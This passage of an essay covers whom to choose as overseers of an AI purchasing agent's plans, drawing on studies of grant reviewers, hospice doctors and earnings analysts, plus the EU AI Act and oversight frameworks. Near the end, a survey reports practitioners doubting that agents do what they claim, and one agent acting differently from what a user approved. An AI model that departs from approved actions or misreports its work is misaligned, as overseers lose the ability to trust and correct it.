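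The effects of favouritism and information were both positive. Each additional related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Favouritism accounted for about 0.5 points, as much as an application would gain if its quality rose by a quarter of a standard deviation. Every 100 later citations went with a 0.67-point higher chance of funding for an unrelated applicant and a 1.09-point higher chance for a related one. The size of this information effect is uncertain. In Li's 2013 draft, quality counted for over 50% more when the applicant was related, but *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites 30% from a 2015 version.

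To find the net effect, Li simulated the decisions committees would have made if they had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 applications would have had a different result, and the funded projects would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association's summary of that version, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

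A biased reviewer can improve the selection of projects because bias matters only near the cutoff. Suppose a project deserves funding if it is worth at least 70 points, and a reviewer adds 5 points to anything in her own area. The bonus changes the result only for projects she would otherwise put between 65 and 70, which nearly deserve funding. Her knowledge can change the result for any project that an outsider would misjudge, including an excellent one that looks ordinary. In Li's model, a committee that knows about the bonus should still listen to the reviewer unless the bonus is so large that her recommendation gives no useful information about whether the project is worth at least 70.

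The result covers only some kinds of closeness. NIH rules already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part, so Li measured the effect of a shared field with the strongest personal stakes removed. The reviewers were also judging largely finished research. They may have been good at seeing its value without being good at predicting where a new line of work would lead ten years later.

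### Close reviewers who score more harshly

Reviewers who know a subject well can also judge work on it more harshly. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, some of whom worked on the disease in question and some in other fields. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals. They gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and the nearest reviewers scored 1.1 points lower on a 10-point scale than the most distant.

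Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary reviews, in which reviewers knew the applicants' names. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from 2009 to 2012. Reviewers rated both the application and their own expertise on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most expert reviewers scored applications about 0.84 points more harshly than the least expert. Since 90% of the reviewers rated themselves as working in or very near the subject, the comparison is mostly between experts and people with slightly less expertise.

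Both teams suggest that experts notice more flaws. Random assignment shows that closeness to a subject lowered the scores in the medical school's competition. But neither team measured how the research turned out, so nobody can say whether the experts were too harsh or the others too generous.

These results may differ from Li's because the researchers measured closeness differently. Li used whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, and a reviewer who has done so has already found the applicant's work useful. Boudreau and colleagues, and Gallo and colleagues, measured knowledge of the subject, which a reviewer can have without thinking well of the applicant. The reviews that Gallo and colleagues studied give this explanation some support, since expertise made less difference to the scores senior reviewers gave and to the scores senior applicants received. Perhaps people who have been in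 a field for a long time know one another's record and make allowances. The results may also differ because Li studied committees' decisions after discussion, while the other two teams studied individual scores.

An organisation has to check the records of overseers who are close to a case before correcting their judgements, because closeness can make them too harsh as well as too lenient. A pharmacist who specialises in cold storage might be too hard on every plan that involves a refrigerator, while another might be too easy on any plan from a supplier she likes.

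Closeness may also increase noise. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders that score applications from 1 to 7. A typical score lay 0.57 points from the average for its application. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Some of this disagreement may be useful, since two specialists can each see something real that the other has missed. But an organisation with only one specialist can't tell whether that person's view is an insight or a stray opinion.

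### Doctors who know their dying patients

The best-known evidence that closeness harms a forecast comes from hospice care. For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. The doctors gave their answers to the researchers, not the patients, so they had no need to soften them. The study collected forecasts from 343 doctors for 468 patients, half of whom died within 24 days.

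Only 20% of the forecasts were accurate, meaning actual survival was within a third of the prediction. 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. Patients who died very soon raised that average considerably, because a forecast of 60 days for someone who dies after two days counts as a thirtyfold error. Even so, only 34% of patients lived between half and twice as long as predicted.

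Christakis and Lamont report that doctors who knew a patient better were more likely to be wrong. They suggest that doctors with less contact might do better, perhaps because they are less personally invested in the outcome. In a commentary printed with the article, the physician Julia Smith agrees that doctors become attached to patients they have known for years and hate to admit that death is near.

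The article found that doctors who had known a patient longer were more likely to be too pessimistic, whereas they should have been too hopeful if attachment were the cause. Each additional year of acquaintance raised the odds of a pessimistic forecast, as against a correct one, by 12%. The whole study had 81 pessimistic forecasts and 92 correct ones, or odds of 0.88, and five more years of acquaintance would raise those odds to about 1.55. Recent contact had a similar effect, since each day after the last examination lowered the odds of a pessimistic error by 3%. The article gives no matching figure for optimistic errors.

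Other explanations fit these results better. A doctor who remembers a patient in good health may be struck by the decline and expect it to continue at the same speed. Patients often enter a hospice during a crisis, so a doctor who examined a patient that week may have seen them at their worst. Doctors may also have known some patients for longer because their illnesses progressed slowly. Closeness harms the judgement in the first two cases, by giving the doctor access to vivid details, but not in the third.

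Experience had the opposite effect to knowing the patient well, and seems to have made doctors' forecasts more accurate. The quarter of doctors who had practised longest had 63% lower odds of an optimistic error and 78% lower odds of a pessimistic one. But no uninvolved doctor made a forecast for the same patients, so the study can't show that a second opinion from a stranger would have been more accurate.

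The study also seems to offer evidence about forecast horizons, because forecasts of longer survival were further from the truth. The table gives the average ratio of predicted to actual survival. (The article labels these figures as percentage overestimates, but their overall value of 526% matches the factor of 5.3, so they are evidently ratios.)

| Survival | Patients grouped by predicted survival | Patients grouped by actual survival |
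|---|---|---|
| 1–30 days | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 31–90 days | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 91–180 days | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Over 180 days | 18.7 | 0.7 |

Even if the horizon has no effect on error, error can seem to grow with the horizon, as in the first column of ratios, or shrink, as in the second. Suppose four patients each live for 30 days, and their doctors predict 15, 30, 60 and 240 days. The ratios are 0.5, 1, 2 and 8, so the error seems to rise with the length of the forecast, although every patient lived equally long. A long forecast is more likely than a short one to be an overestimate because overestimating is one way to arrive at a long forecast.

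Grouping patients by actual survival creates the reverse pattern. If doctors predict 60 days for everyone, the ratio of predicted to actual survival is 6 for a patient who dies after 10 days and 0.5 for one who lives 120 days.

A fair test would fix the horizons in advance by asking each doctor for the chance that the patient will be alive after 30, 90 and 180 days. The researchers would then compare the Brier scores of the doctors' forecasts with those of the base rate at each date. An organisation that asks its overseers when a plan will first cause a shortage would face the same problem as Christakis and Lamont. To avoid it, the organisation could ask for the chance of a shortage by set dates.

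### Forecasts of one's own work and relationships

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even though they are closer to it than anyone else and even when similar work has overrun before. The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross examined this tendency, called the planning fallacy, in a series of studies published in 1994. In one of them, 37 students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took more than 55.

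Students who thought aloud while predicting their own finishing times talked mostly about how the work would go and seldom about past delays. Observers who predicted other people's finishing times made more use of past delays, but they overestimated how long the work would take, whereas the students underestimated it.

Someone with a task to finish has a detailed plan and a stake in finishing on time, and either could make their forecast too optimistic. In one experiment, the optimism disappeared when researchers asked people to connect their past experience with the task ahead, although their stake was unchanged. Much of the error therefore seems to come from access to the plan, which draws attention away from how often such plans have failed.

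Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross made a similar comparison for romantic relationships in 1999. They asked students, and the students' roommates and parents, how long the students' relationships would last. The students were the most confident and optimistic, but their forecasts were less accurate than those of their roommates and parents. Yet the students' ratings of the quality of their relationships predicted survival better than the observers' ratings did. The students had the best information but didn't use it in their forecasts, probably because they hoped the relationship would last. Their stake in the outcome seems to have made their forecasts worse, while access and familiarity made their quality ratings more predictive.

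Head-office staff who helped draw up the two-supplier plan would be in much the same position as these students. They would probably know the plan's weaknesses better than anyone and still underestimate the chance of a shortage.

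## Whether close judges lose their advantage at longer horizons

Matching overseers to horizons makes sense only if different people judge best at different horizons. If ward pharmacists forecast deliveries better than outsiders both for next month and for three years ahead, the hospitals should ask the pharmacists in both cases. The ranking reverses only if the pharmacists' accuracy falls so much faster than the outsiders' that it ends up lower.

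### Three parts of avoidable error

Some error is unavoidable, because nobody today can know which factory will burn down in two years' time. The rest has three parts:

avoidable squared error = missed information + bias² + noise.

Missed information is what the judge fails to predict because she lacks facts that somebody could know today. Bias and noise are the errors she makes with the facts she has. The parts add up because the gap between the best possible forecast and hers consists of two steps that are uncorrelated on average. The first runs from the best possible forecast to the best she could make with her own knowledge, and the second from there to the forecast she actually gives. If she could predict the first step from what she knows, her best forecast would already allow for it. Noise is also unrelated to the first step, because by definition it has nothing to do with the case.

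In the following invented example, a pharmacist and an outside forecaster each predict the percentage of a supplier's orders that will arrive late. The figures are in squared percentage points, so a total of 16 means a typical miss of 4 points.

| Judge and horizon | Missed information | Bias² | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, one month | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Outside forecaster, one month | 13 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
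| Pharmacist, three years | 28 | 16 | 20 | 64 |
| Outside forecaster, three years | 30 | 1 | 5 | 36 |

At one month, the pharmacist knows the drivers and the depot, and her forecast is typically off by 2 points, compared with 4 for the outsider. By the third year, the drivers have changed jobs, and her information advantage has shrunk from 12 to 2. She still forecasts from what she has seen on the ward lately, so her bias has grown to 4 points and her answer depends on whether last week went well. The outsider starts from the usual late rate for similar suppliers. The pharmacist's forecast is now typically off by 8 points and the outsider's by 6.

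The pharmacist stays ahead as long as her lead in information exceeds her extra bias and noise. Her information lead falls from 12 at one month to 2 at three years, while her extra bias and noise rise from 0 to 30. If these changes happen at a steady rate, the two judges perform equally well at a point between 11 and 12 months.

A shrinking lead in information can't reverse the ranking by itself, because a judge who knows everything another judge knows, and a little more, does worse only by using that knowledge badly. If the pharmacist had the same bias and noise as the outsider at three years, her total would be 28 + 1 + 5 = 34, still slightly better than the outsider's 36.

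The ranking would also stay the same if her information kept its value. Suppose she knows that the supplier must leave its depot next year and the outsider does not, which raises his missed information from 30 to 60. His total is then 66, and hers is 64. The specialists who kept their edge on nuclear weapons for 25 years may have had this kind of lasting information.

The judges' ranking would also stay the same if the outsider became as biased and noisy as the pharmacist, because the outsider's total would again be 66 (30 + 16 + 20). The case for matching therefore needs evidence that distant judges get worse more slowly than close judges, as well as evidence that close judges get worse at longer horizons.

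Correcting the pharmacist's steady bias helps less at three years than it would at one month if she were biased there. At three years, the correction lowers her total from 64 to 48, which is still worse than 36 because the noise remains.

### Analysts against a statistical model

The most detailed measurements of these parts come from financial analysts' forecasts. In the working paper *Noise in Expectations*, de Silva and Thesmar (2021) studied the annual earnings per share that US non-financial companies announced between 1990 and 2020. They took the median forecast for one, two and three years ahead, using forecasts that analysts issued within 45 days of a company's annual results.

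Their distant judge was a statistical model. For each year, they fitted several kinds of model to the previous five years of company accounts and share prices, then used the models to forecast the same earnings. The models used only these data, without conversations with managers or other outside information. The table shows squared error as a percentage of average squared earnings. Its last two columns come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

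| Years ahead | Analysts | No change from this year | Statistical model | Model given analysts' forecasts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 20.1% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 36.7% | 34.9% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 42.4% | 35.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

Analysts' earnings forecasts had 29% less error than the model's at one year and 69% more at three years. By the second year, they were less accurate than a forecast that earnings would stay the same.

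To find out why, de Silva and Thesmar used the public data to predict the analysts' forecasts as well as the earnings. Suppose analysts usually forecast $2.00 a share for companies with similar accounts, and those companies usually earn $1.80. The 20-cent gap is bias. If the analysts forecast $2.10 for one of these companies, the extra 10 cents must reflect either private information or noise. Across many companies, these extra amounts correlate with earnings only to the extent that they reflect information, so the correlation can be used to separate information from noise.

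The next table averages the results over seven kinds of model. The units are again percentages of average squared earnings, but here de Silva and Thesmar first divided earnings by the share price, so the figures don't match the first table exactly.

| Years ahead | Information advantage | Bias² | Noise | Analysts' error minus the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.68 | 2.39 | 1.58 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 11.36 | 5.19 | +11.92 |
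| 3 | 5.62 | 12.59 | 8.65 | +15.62 |

On these figures, bias and noise explain the analysts' entire loss of their lead, since their private information was worth as much at three years as at one. Information also stayed flat, and bias and noise both rose, when de Silva and Thesmar kept only companies with forecasts at all three horizons. That restriction matters because fewer companies have three-year forecasts, and those that do are larger, older and more profitable.

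In the published version, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) report instead that the analysts' information advantage "decays rapidly", while bias and noise still grow strongly. For their main estimates in the working paper, they had assumed that analysts give their private information the right weight. When they dropped that assumption, they found that analysts overreacted to private information at long horizons and that its value declined slightly, which hinted at the later result.

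The first table also suggests that the advantage decays somewhat. Adding the analysts' forecasts to the model reduced error by 5.6 points at one year but only 0.7 at three. Noise would cause part of that drop, because it makes information harder to extract. A simple correction can recover at most I²/(I + N), where I is the information advantage and N is the noise. With the working paper's estimates, that maximum falls by half, from 4.4 to 2.2. The actual gain fell by seven eighths, although the mix of companies changed too. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of analysts' earnings estimates, likewise found that differences between analysts matter more for forecasts made nearer the announcement.

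What the hospitals should do depends on which account is right. If the pharmacist's information lasts, they should ask for her three-year forecast and correct it, but if it decays, even the corrected forecast will be of little use.

A forecaster who understood how earnings behave would fall back on the long-run average for distant years, so her bias and noise would shrink. De Silva and Thesmar show that several standard theories of forecasting predict this pattern, but they found that bias and noise grow with the horizon. They propose that people mix a careful estimate with a rough guess based on the current figure, and rely more on the guess when the careful estimate is less accurate. If so, a pharmacist with little idea how a supplier will perform in the third year would give an answer close to this month's late rate.

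In the working paper's estimates, moving from one analyst to an unlimited number would cut noise from 1.8% to 0.4% at one year, but only from 6.5% to 3.2% at three years. About half of the three-year noise was therefore common to all the analysts, so adding more of them would not remove it.

The study shows a crossing between informed people and a statistical model, not between close and distant people. Distant people are less disciplined than the model, which applies the same formula every time and isn't swayed by hope for good results. The economists Halperin and Mazlish studied made forecasts that were most extreme at the longest horizons, though few of them can have been close to the economies of all the countries they covered. In *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) attribute 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' squared error to noise, about as much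 as to bias. An outside forecaster may do better than a pharmacist at three years if he sticks to base rates, but an outsider won't necessarily do so.

### When last year's earnings predict better than analysts

Another large study, *A Re-Examination of Analysts’ Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2012), also compared analysts with about the crudest forecast possible, which assumes no change. That forecast was again more accurate than the analysts' over longer horizons, and also for smaller or younger companies and when analysts predicted large changes.

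In an earlier draft, Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2010) give the comparison month by month for 1983 to 2008, measuring average error as a percentage of share price. For a $50 share, analysts were closer than the no-change forecast by $1.41 in the month of the announcement and by about 18 cents eleven months before it. Analysts were further off than the no-change forecast by 7 cents 23 months before the announcement and by about 20 cents 35 months before.

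Much of the analysts' early lead came from having newer figures. The no-change forecast in this comparison used the last full year's earnings, so by the month of the announcement it was a year out of date. When Bradshaw and colleagues updated it with each quarter's results, the analysts' largest lead fell from 2.82% of the share price to 0.62%. A pharmacist's lead over head office may also come largely from newer figures, since she sees today's stock while head office sees last month's report.

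Optimism seems to explain much of the loss at longer horizons. Twenty-three months ahead, analysts predicted a rise in earnings 47,260 times and a fall only 3,903 times. The no-change forecast was closer than their predictions of a rise by 0.29% of the share price, but their predictions of a fall were closer than the no-change forecast by 1.68%. Perhaps analysts usually have a definite reason when they predict a fall, but predict growth when they have no information about the distant future.

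Analysts also did worst on new companies. At 35 months, the no-change forecast was closer than theirs by 1.16% of the share price for companies in their first year in the data, but by only 0.12% for those with at least five years of data. This is consistent with the finding that nearby analysts had their greatest advantage over other analysts in small cities and remote areas, because an analyst can know more about an obscure company than other analysts and still forecast its earnings less accurately than a simple rule.

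One check in the draft by Bradshaw and colleagues weakens the case that analysts eventually fall behind the no-change forecast. Few analysts publish forecasts for the third year, so the main comparison used constructed ones, which extended the two-year forecast at the analysts' long-term growth rate. With explicit three-year forecasts instead, analysts still had a small lead at 35 months, equal to 0.20% of the share price. De Silva and Thesmar also used explicit forecasts and found the reverse. However, they studied different companies and measured squared errors, which give more weight to very large misses than the draft's average errors do. The horizon at which close judges fall behind may therefore depend on how much an organisation cares about rare, large mistakes.

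In the published article, Bradshaw and colleagues extended the analysts' one-year forecast to the second and third years. Their most surprising result was that this extension was more accurate than both the no-change forecast and the analysts' own forecasts for those years. What analysts knew about next year was evidently still useful for the year after, and whatever they added when thinking about the later years made their forecasts worse.

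The hospitals could apply this by asking the pharmacist about next month's deliveries, where her information is good, and adjusting her answer toward the base rate to get the three-year forecast. Whether this would work for late orders depends on how well one month's late rate predicts later ones, which the hospitals could check in their delivery records.

### Where the deciding information lies

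Company managers are closer to their own companies than any analyst is. They can see the accounts before publication, know the staff and have a large stake in the results. If closeness alone determined accuracy at short horizons, managers should forecast next year's earnings better than analysts do.

Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that whether managers or analysts forecast a company's earnings more accurately depends on what determines those earnings. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on their own decisions and outsiders would have struggled to predict those decisions, such as when the company had unusually large inventories, had spare capacity or was making a loss. Analysts were more accurate when earnings moved with the wider economy, such as with national income or energy costs. When earnings moved closely with the company's industry,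 the two were about equally accurate, although people commonly think of analysts as industry specialists.

Both groups were forecasting annual earnings, so which group judged better changed even though the time horizon did not. In terms of the three-part split, each group lacked some of the other's information. The distant judge can therefore forecast more accurately because of information alone, however unbiased and consistent the close judge is.

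This suggests a rival to matching by horizon, which is to choose the judge who has access to the facts that will decide the outcome, whenever it occurs. The two rules often agree, because a three-year period leaves more time for events elsewhere to intervene and for local facts to go out of date. They disagree about some of the hospitals' questions:

| Horizon | Deciding facts lie inside the hospitals | Deciding facts lie outside |
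|---|---|---|
| One week | Will the ward run out of saline before Friday's delivery? | Will a port strike delay this week's orders? |
| Three years | Will ward staff still refuse to use the cheaper syringes? | Will the supplier's overseas factory lose its licence? |

Matching by horizon assigns both one-week questions to the pharmacist and both three-year questions to the outside forecaster. Matching by where the relevant facts are found assigns the port strike to the forecaster, who follows labour disputes, and the syringes to the pharmacist, who knows why staff refuse them.

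The rival rule explains several results that horizon alone does not. Nuclear specialists could check the conditions for building a bomb, which may be why they kept their lead for so long. Local analysts lost their lead on quarterly earnings during lockdown, when a nationwide shock decided many companies' results. But Hutton and colleagues did not compare short horizons with long ones. They showed that the location of the facts can change which judges do better. The claim that location matters more than the date is an inference from the other studies.

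*Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021), a research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the relative accuracy of managers' forecasts rose by about 6.5% in the recession compared with normal times. This complicates the rule that analysts have the edge when the wider economy drives earnings, because under that rule analysts should gain on managers in a downturn. The summary's explanation is that managers can better work out how a downturn will affect their own company's earnings.

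Knowing where an event starts is therefore not enough to choose the judge. A forecaster may be the best judge of whether a drug will become scarce nationally, while the ward pharmacist may still be the best judge of whether her hospital will run short, because she knows which patients could switch to another drug. When both outcomes are uncertain, the hospitals would need both judgements.

### Distance and abstract thinking

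The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory offers a reason to match distant judges to distant consequences. According to the theory, people think about something more abstractly the further away it is in time, space, social ties or likelihood. A pharmacist pictures the van and the loading bay when she thinks about tomorrow's delivery, but thinks of keeping patients supplied when she considers deliveries in three years. An outsider, who is already distant, might find it easier to set the details aside and see the general pattern on which a long plan depends.

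The argument holds only if distance makes people think more abstractly and abstract thinking makes their long-range forecasts more accurate. A 2015 review of published experiments found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction, but recent attempts to repeat such experiments have mostly failed.

The largest, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), pooled data from 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants. The researchers measured abstraction by asking people to choose between a description of how someone does an everyday action and a description of why. For locking a door, the choices could be "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The researchers varied whether the action was close or distant in one of the four ways.

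For distance in time, the difference between the groups was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. People chose the abstract description for an average of 9.4 out of 19 actions when the actions were far in the future and 9.1 when they were close. The effect of distance in space was 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Both could easily have been zero. A new experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of time, whereas the typical earlier experiment had 70.

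Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the wrong direction, with people describing those close to them more abstractly. But the abstract descriptions also sounded more favourable, and people may prefer to describe those close to them favourably. The effect vanished once Calderon and colleagues allowed for this.

The same adjustment made the effect of time look a little stronger. When the two descriptions sounded equally favourable, distance in time raised the odds of an abstract choice by about a quarter. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, objects that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language used, and that some translations and descriptions of distance were poor. Its reanalysis and new experiment both found an effect of time. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the small effect, since excluding participants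 who failed a comprehension check didn't change the estimate of 0.08.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports similar problems in the wider literature. The researchers sampled 20 published studies and repeated them with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate. A small effect of time on abstraction may well exist, but it would be too weak to justify choosing one overseer over another.

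Even a large effect wouldn't show that distant judges forecast better. The participants in the multi-laboratory project chose descriptions of actions, and nobody scored their choices against an outcome. An abstract thought can be accurate, such as "hospitals with a single supplier have more shortages", or empty, such as "long partnerships build resilience". A base rate comes from counting actual cases, and a judge can use one without thinking abstractly about the plan. People stopped being optimistic about their own deadlines once they connected past experience with the task, even though they were no further from it.

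### Studies that vary both closeness and horizon

Very few studies have compared closer and more distant people on the same outcomes at several horizons. The long-range study of world politics did, and found that neither group overtook the other at longer horizons on questions about nuclear weapons or borders. But its specialists were close only in that they belonged to a field, and even its shortest horizon was longer than the three-year plan.

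Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard come closest to testing the effect of access to details. They studied analysts who differed in their exposure to social media data, which reveal more about a company's near future than its distant future. They expected such data to draw effort away from long-term questions, and their results confirmed this. With more exposure, analysts' short-term forecasts became more informative about companies' later earnings, while their long-term forecasts became less informative.

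Matching by horizon assumes this kind of trade-off, which may arise simply because close judges have less time for distant questions, even if they aren't biased or inconsistent by nature. A pharmacist who receives live stock figures might forecast next week's shortages better but give less thought to the third year of the contract. If lack of time is the cause, relieving her of the daily checks for part of the week could improve her long-range forecasts without bringing in an outsider. However, the analysts differed only in the data available to them, so the result can't show how familiarity with people or a stake in the outcome would affect judgments at different horizons.

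## Assigning overseers to an agent's actions and plans

A plan usually has several consequences, and the person best placed to foresee one may be a poor judge of another. An organisation should therefore assign overseers to individual consequences rather than whole plans. The rule below draws on the findings about analysts, grant reviewers, doctors and political forecasters, but nobody has tested it as a whole, so an organisation that adopts it should record the results and change the rule if they contradict it.

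### The assignment rule

1. List the consequences that matter. The two-supplier plan would save money, might cause a shortage, and could lead the suppliers that the hospitals drop to close their accounts.
2. Give each consequence a date and a way to check it. "Could weaken resilience" might become "Will any ward go 24 hours without an essential drug before 30 June 2028?", which the stock records will answer.
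3. Note whether the organisation could undo the action, until when and at what cost.
4. Ask whether local facts or general ones will decide the outcome.
5. Choose the judge with the lowest expected error on that kind of question at that forecast horizon.
6. Let the people who would bear the consequence judge how much it matters, and let forecasters judge how likely it is.
7. Decide in advance what happens if the judges disagree or run out of time.

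Overseers don't need to forecast as far ahead when an action can be undone. If the hospitals can leave the two-supplier contract after 12 months, today's overseers mainly need to forecast the first year and whether warning signs would show by the end of it. But they also have to ask whether leaving would still help. If the dropped suppliers have sold their capacity to other customers by then, cancelling the contract will not bring them back.

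Choosing the judge with the lowest expected error, which includes missed information, bias and noise, requires a record of the judges answering the same questions. Suppose the pharmacist's average Brier score is 0.03 better than the head-office buyer's, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. After 40 questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2/√40, or about 0.03, so her lead could easily be luck. After 400 questions it is 0.01, and her lead is probably real. The hospitals could collect 400 delivery forecasts within weeks, but they will never have 400 three-year contracts to compare. Without a record, they should start from the base rate and prefer a judge who can see the facts that will decide the outcome and has little to gain from the answer.

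Overseers should judge how much an outcome matters before others forecast how likely it is. Suppose pharmacists, doctors, patients' representatives and the finance department agree that a serious shortage would cost $25 million. A saving of $2 million then justifies a risk of up to 8%. The forecasters, who don't know this limit, put the risk at 12%, so the plan fails. If neither group sees the other's figure, neither can easily adjust its own to get the verdict it wants.

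When judges disagree about a plan, the organisation should first find out whether they disagree about likelihood or about worth. If they disagree about likelihood, they can exchange facts and revise their estimates once, and the organisation can then take a weighted average. If they disagree about worth, someone with the authority to decide must do so, and the organisation should name that person in advance. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles in a hiring example, they noticed that each of two official overseers might leave the job to the other.

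The default when time runs out should depend on the action. A three-year contract can usually wait another week, but an insulin order may not be able to, and blocking it could do more harm than approving it.

### Five decisions of the purchasing agent

| Decision | Question, date and check | Can the hospitals undo it? | Where the deciding facts lie | Who judges likelihood | Who judges worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
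| Reorder a week's saline | Will it reach the ward by Friday? (delivery record) | Yes, until dispatch | Inside | Automatic check, with the ward pharmacist for unusual orders | Ward pharmacist |
| Buy extra stock before a possible port strike | Will a strike delay deliveries this month? (delivery record) | Partly: no returns, but wards can use the stock later | Outside | Outside forecaster | Ward pharmacist, who weighs delay against waste |
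| Pay $300,000 in advance for a discount | Will the supplier deliver in full within 90 days? (delivery record) | No | Outside, mostly in the supplier's accounts | Head-office buyer | Finance director |
| Use a cheaper syringe for three years | Will nurses still ask for the old one in the third year? (ward requests) | Yes, at some cost | Inside | Ward pharmacist, corrected toward the base rate | Nurses and patients' representatives |
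| Rely on two suppliers for three years | Will any ward go 24 hours without an essential drug within 12, 24 or 36 months? (stock records) | After 12 months, if other suppliers will still take orders | Both | Outside forecaster and ward pharmacist, each for one part | The group that set the cost of a shortage |

The strike and syringe cases go to the overseers who can see the deciding facts, though a rule based only on time horizon would assign them to others.

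The two-supplier plan needs both judges because the question has two parts. The outside forecaster estimates a 40% chance that one of the suppliers will fail to deliver an essential drug within the three years. The pharmacist estimates a 30% chance that, if this happens, at least one ward will be unable to switch to another drug in time. The combined risk is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. If the pharmacist's estimate were 20%, the risk would be 8% and the plan would be barely acceptable, so a local judgement can decide a three-year plan even when the disruption starts far away.

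### How organisations divide oversight by timescale

An air traffic control example by Gaube and colleagues shows how such a division could work. In it, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend new routes. Each controller watches one sector of airspace continuously and accepts or overrides the recommendations. Supervisors follow several sectors over a whole shift, and can split a busy sector or merge quiet ones. Engineers and experienced controllers look for trends in weekly or monthly reviews, or straight after a safety incident, and developers can retrain the system if they find a fault.

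Each group in the example has powers that suit the timescale it watches. The same should apply in the hospitals, since a forecaster who expects a shortage in the second year can't prevent it unless someone at head office has agreed to act on the forecast.

Gaube and colleagues wrote the example to illustrate a template for planning oversight, and they did not measure whether the division makes flying safer. The example also divides people by how often they look at the system rather than by how far ahead they forecast. Someone who reviews the system monthly can find a fault that has been growing for weeks, but nobody in the example predicts where a plan will lead in three years.

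International recommendations for AI agents also spread oversight over several timescales. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew them up after a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. The contributors accept that people can't approve every step of a long task. They recommend that people make decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and otherwise monitor the agent or review finished actions in batches. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour, and a limit that the user has set.

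None of these criteria covers how far ahead the consequence lies. This matters because the contributors also recommend relaxing approval as an agent demonstrates reliability, which it can do only on outcomes that have already occurred. After 10,000 successful orders, the purchasing agent may deserve more freedom to place orders, but it still has no record on three-year contracts.

### What European law requires of overseers

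Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand what the systems can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret output, and override or stop a system. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

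Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can make people responsible for oversight without giving them the means to prevent harm. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. The Act does not require overseers to have a forecasting record or to be at any particular distance from the case. It generally requires two people to confirm a match when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, but otherwise does not set the number of overseers.

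The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation should check the current text for the date that applies to its system. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list, so the hospitals' agent would probably fall outside these duties unless it also took part in decisions about patients.

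### How well users anticipate an agent

An overseer has to anticipate what an agent will do before they can foresee the consequences of its work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to do. Interviewees felt most confident about what they could see, such as changed files, and much less confident about how an agent chose its actions. One interviewee approved a request, and the agent did something different from what they had expected.

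Practitioners learn what an agent has done mainly by checking its work. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% read its logs or reasoning. These checks help them correct finished work, but don't show that they can predict the agent's next action.

All these figures are self-reports, and nobody compared the practitioners' predictions with what their agents did. The hospitals could easily make that comparison by having the pharmacist write down which supplier she expects the agent to choose before it chooses one. If she is often wrong, her approval of a plan in outline means little, because she is approving steps the agent may not take.

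The practitioners already pay attention to reversibility. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let it delete them. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should state whether and how the user can undo the action.

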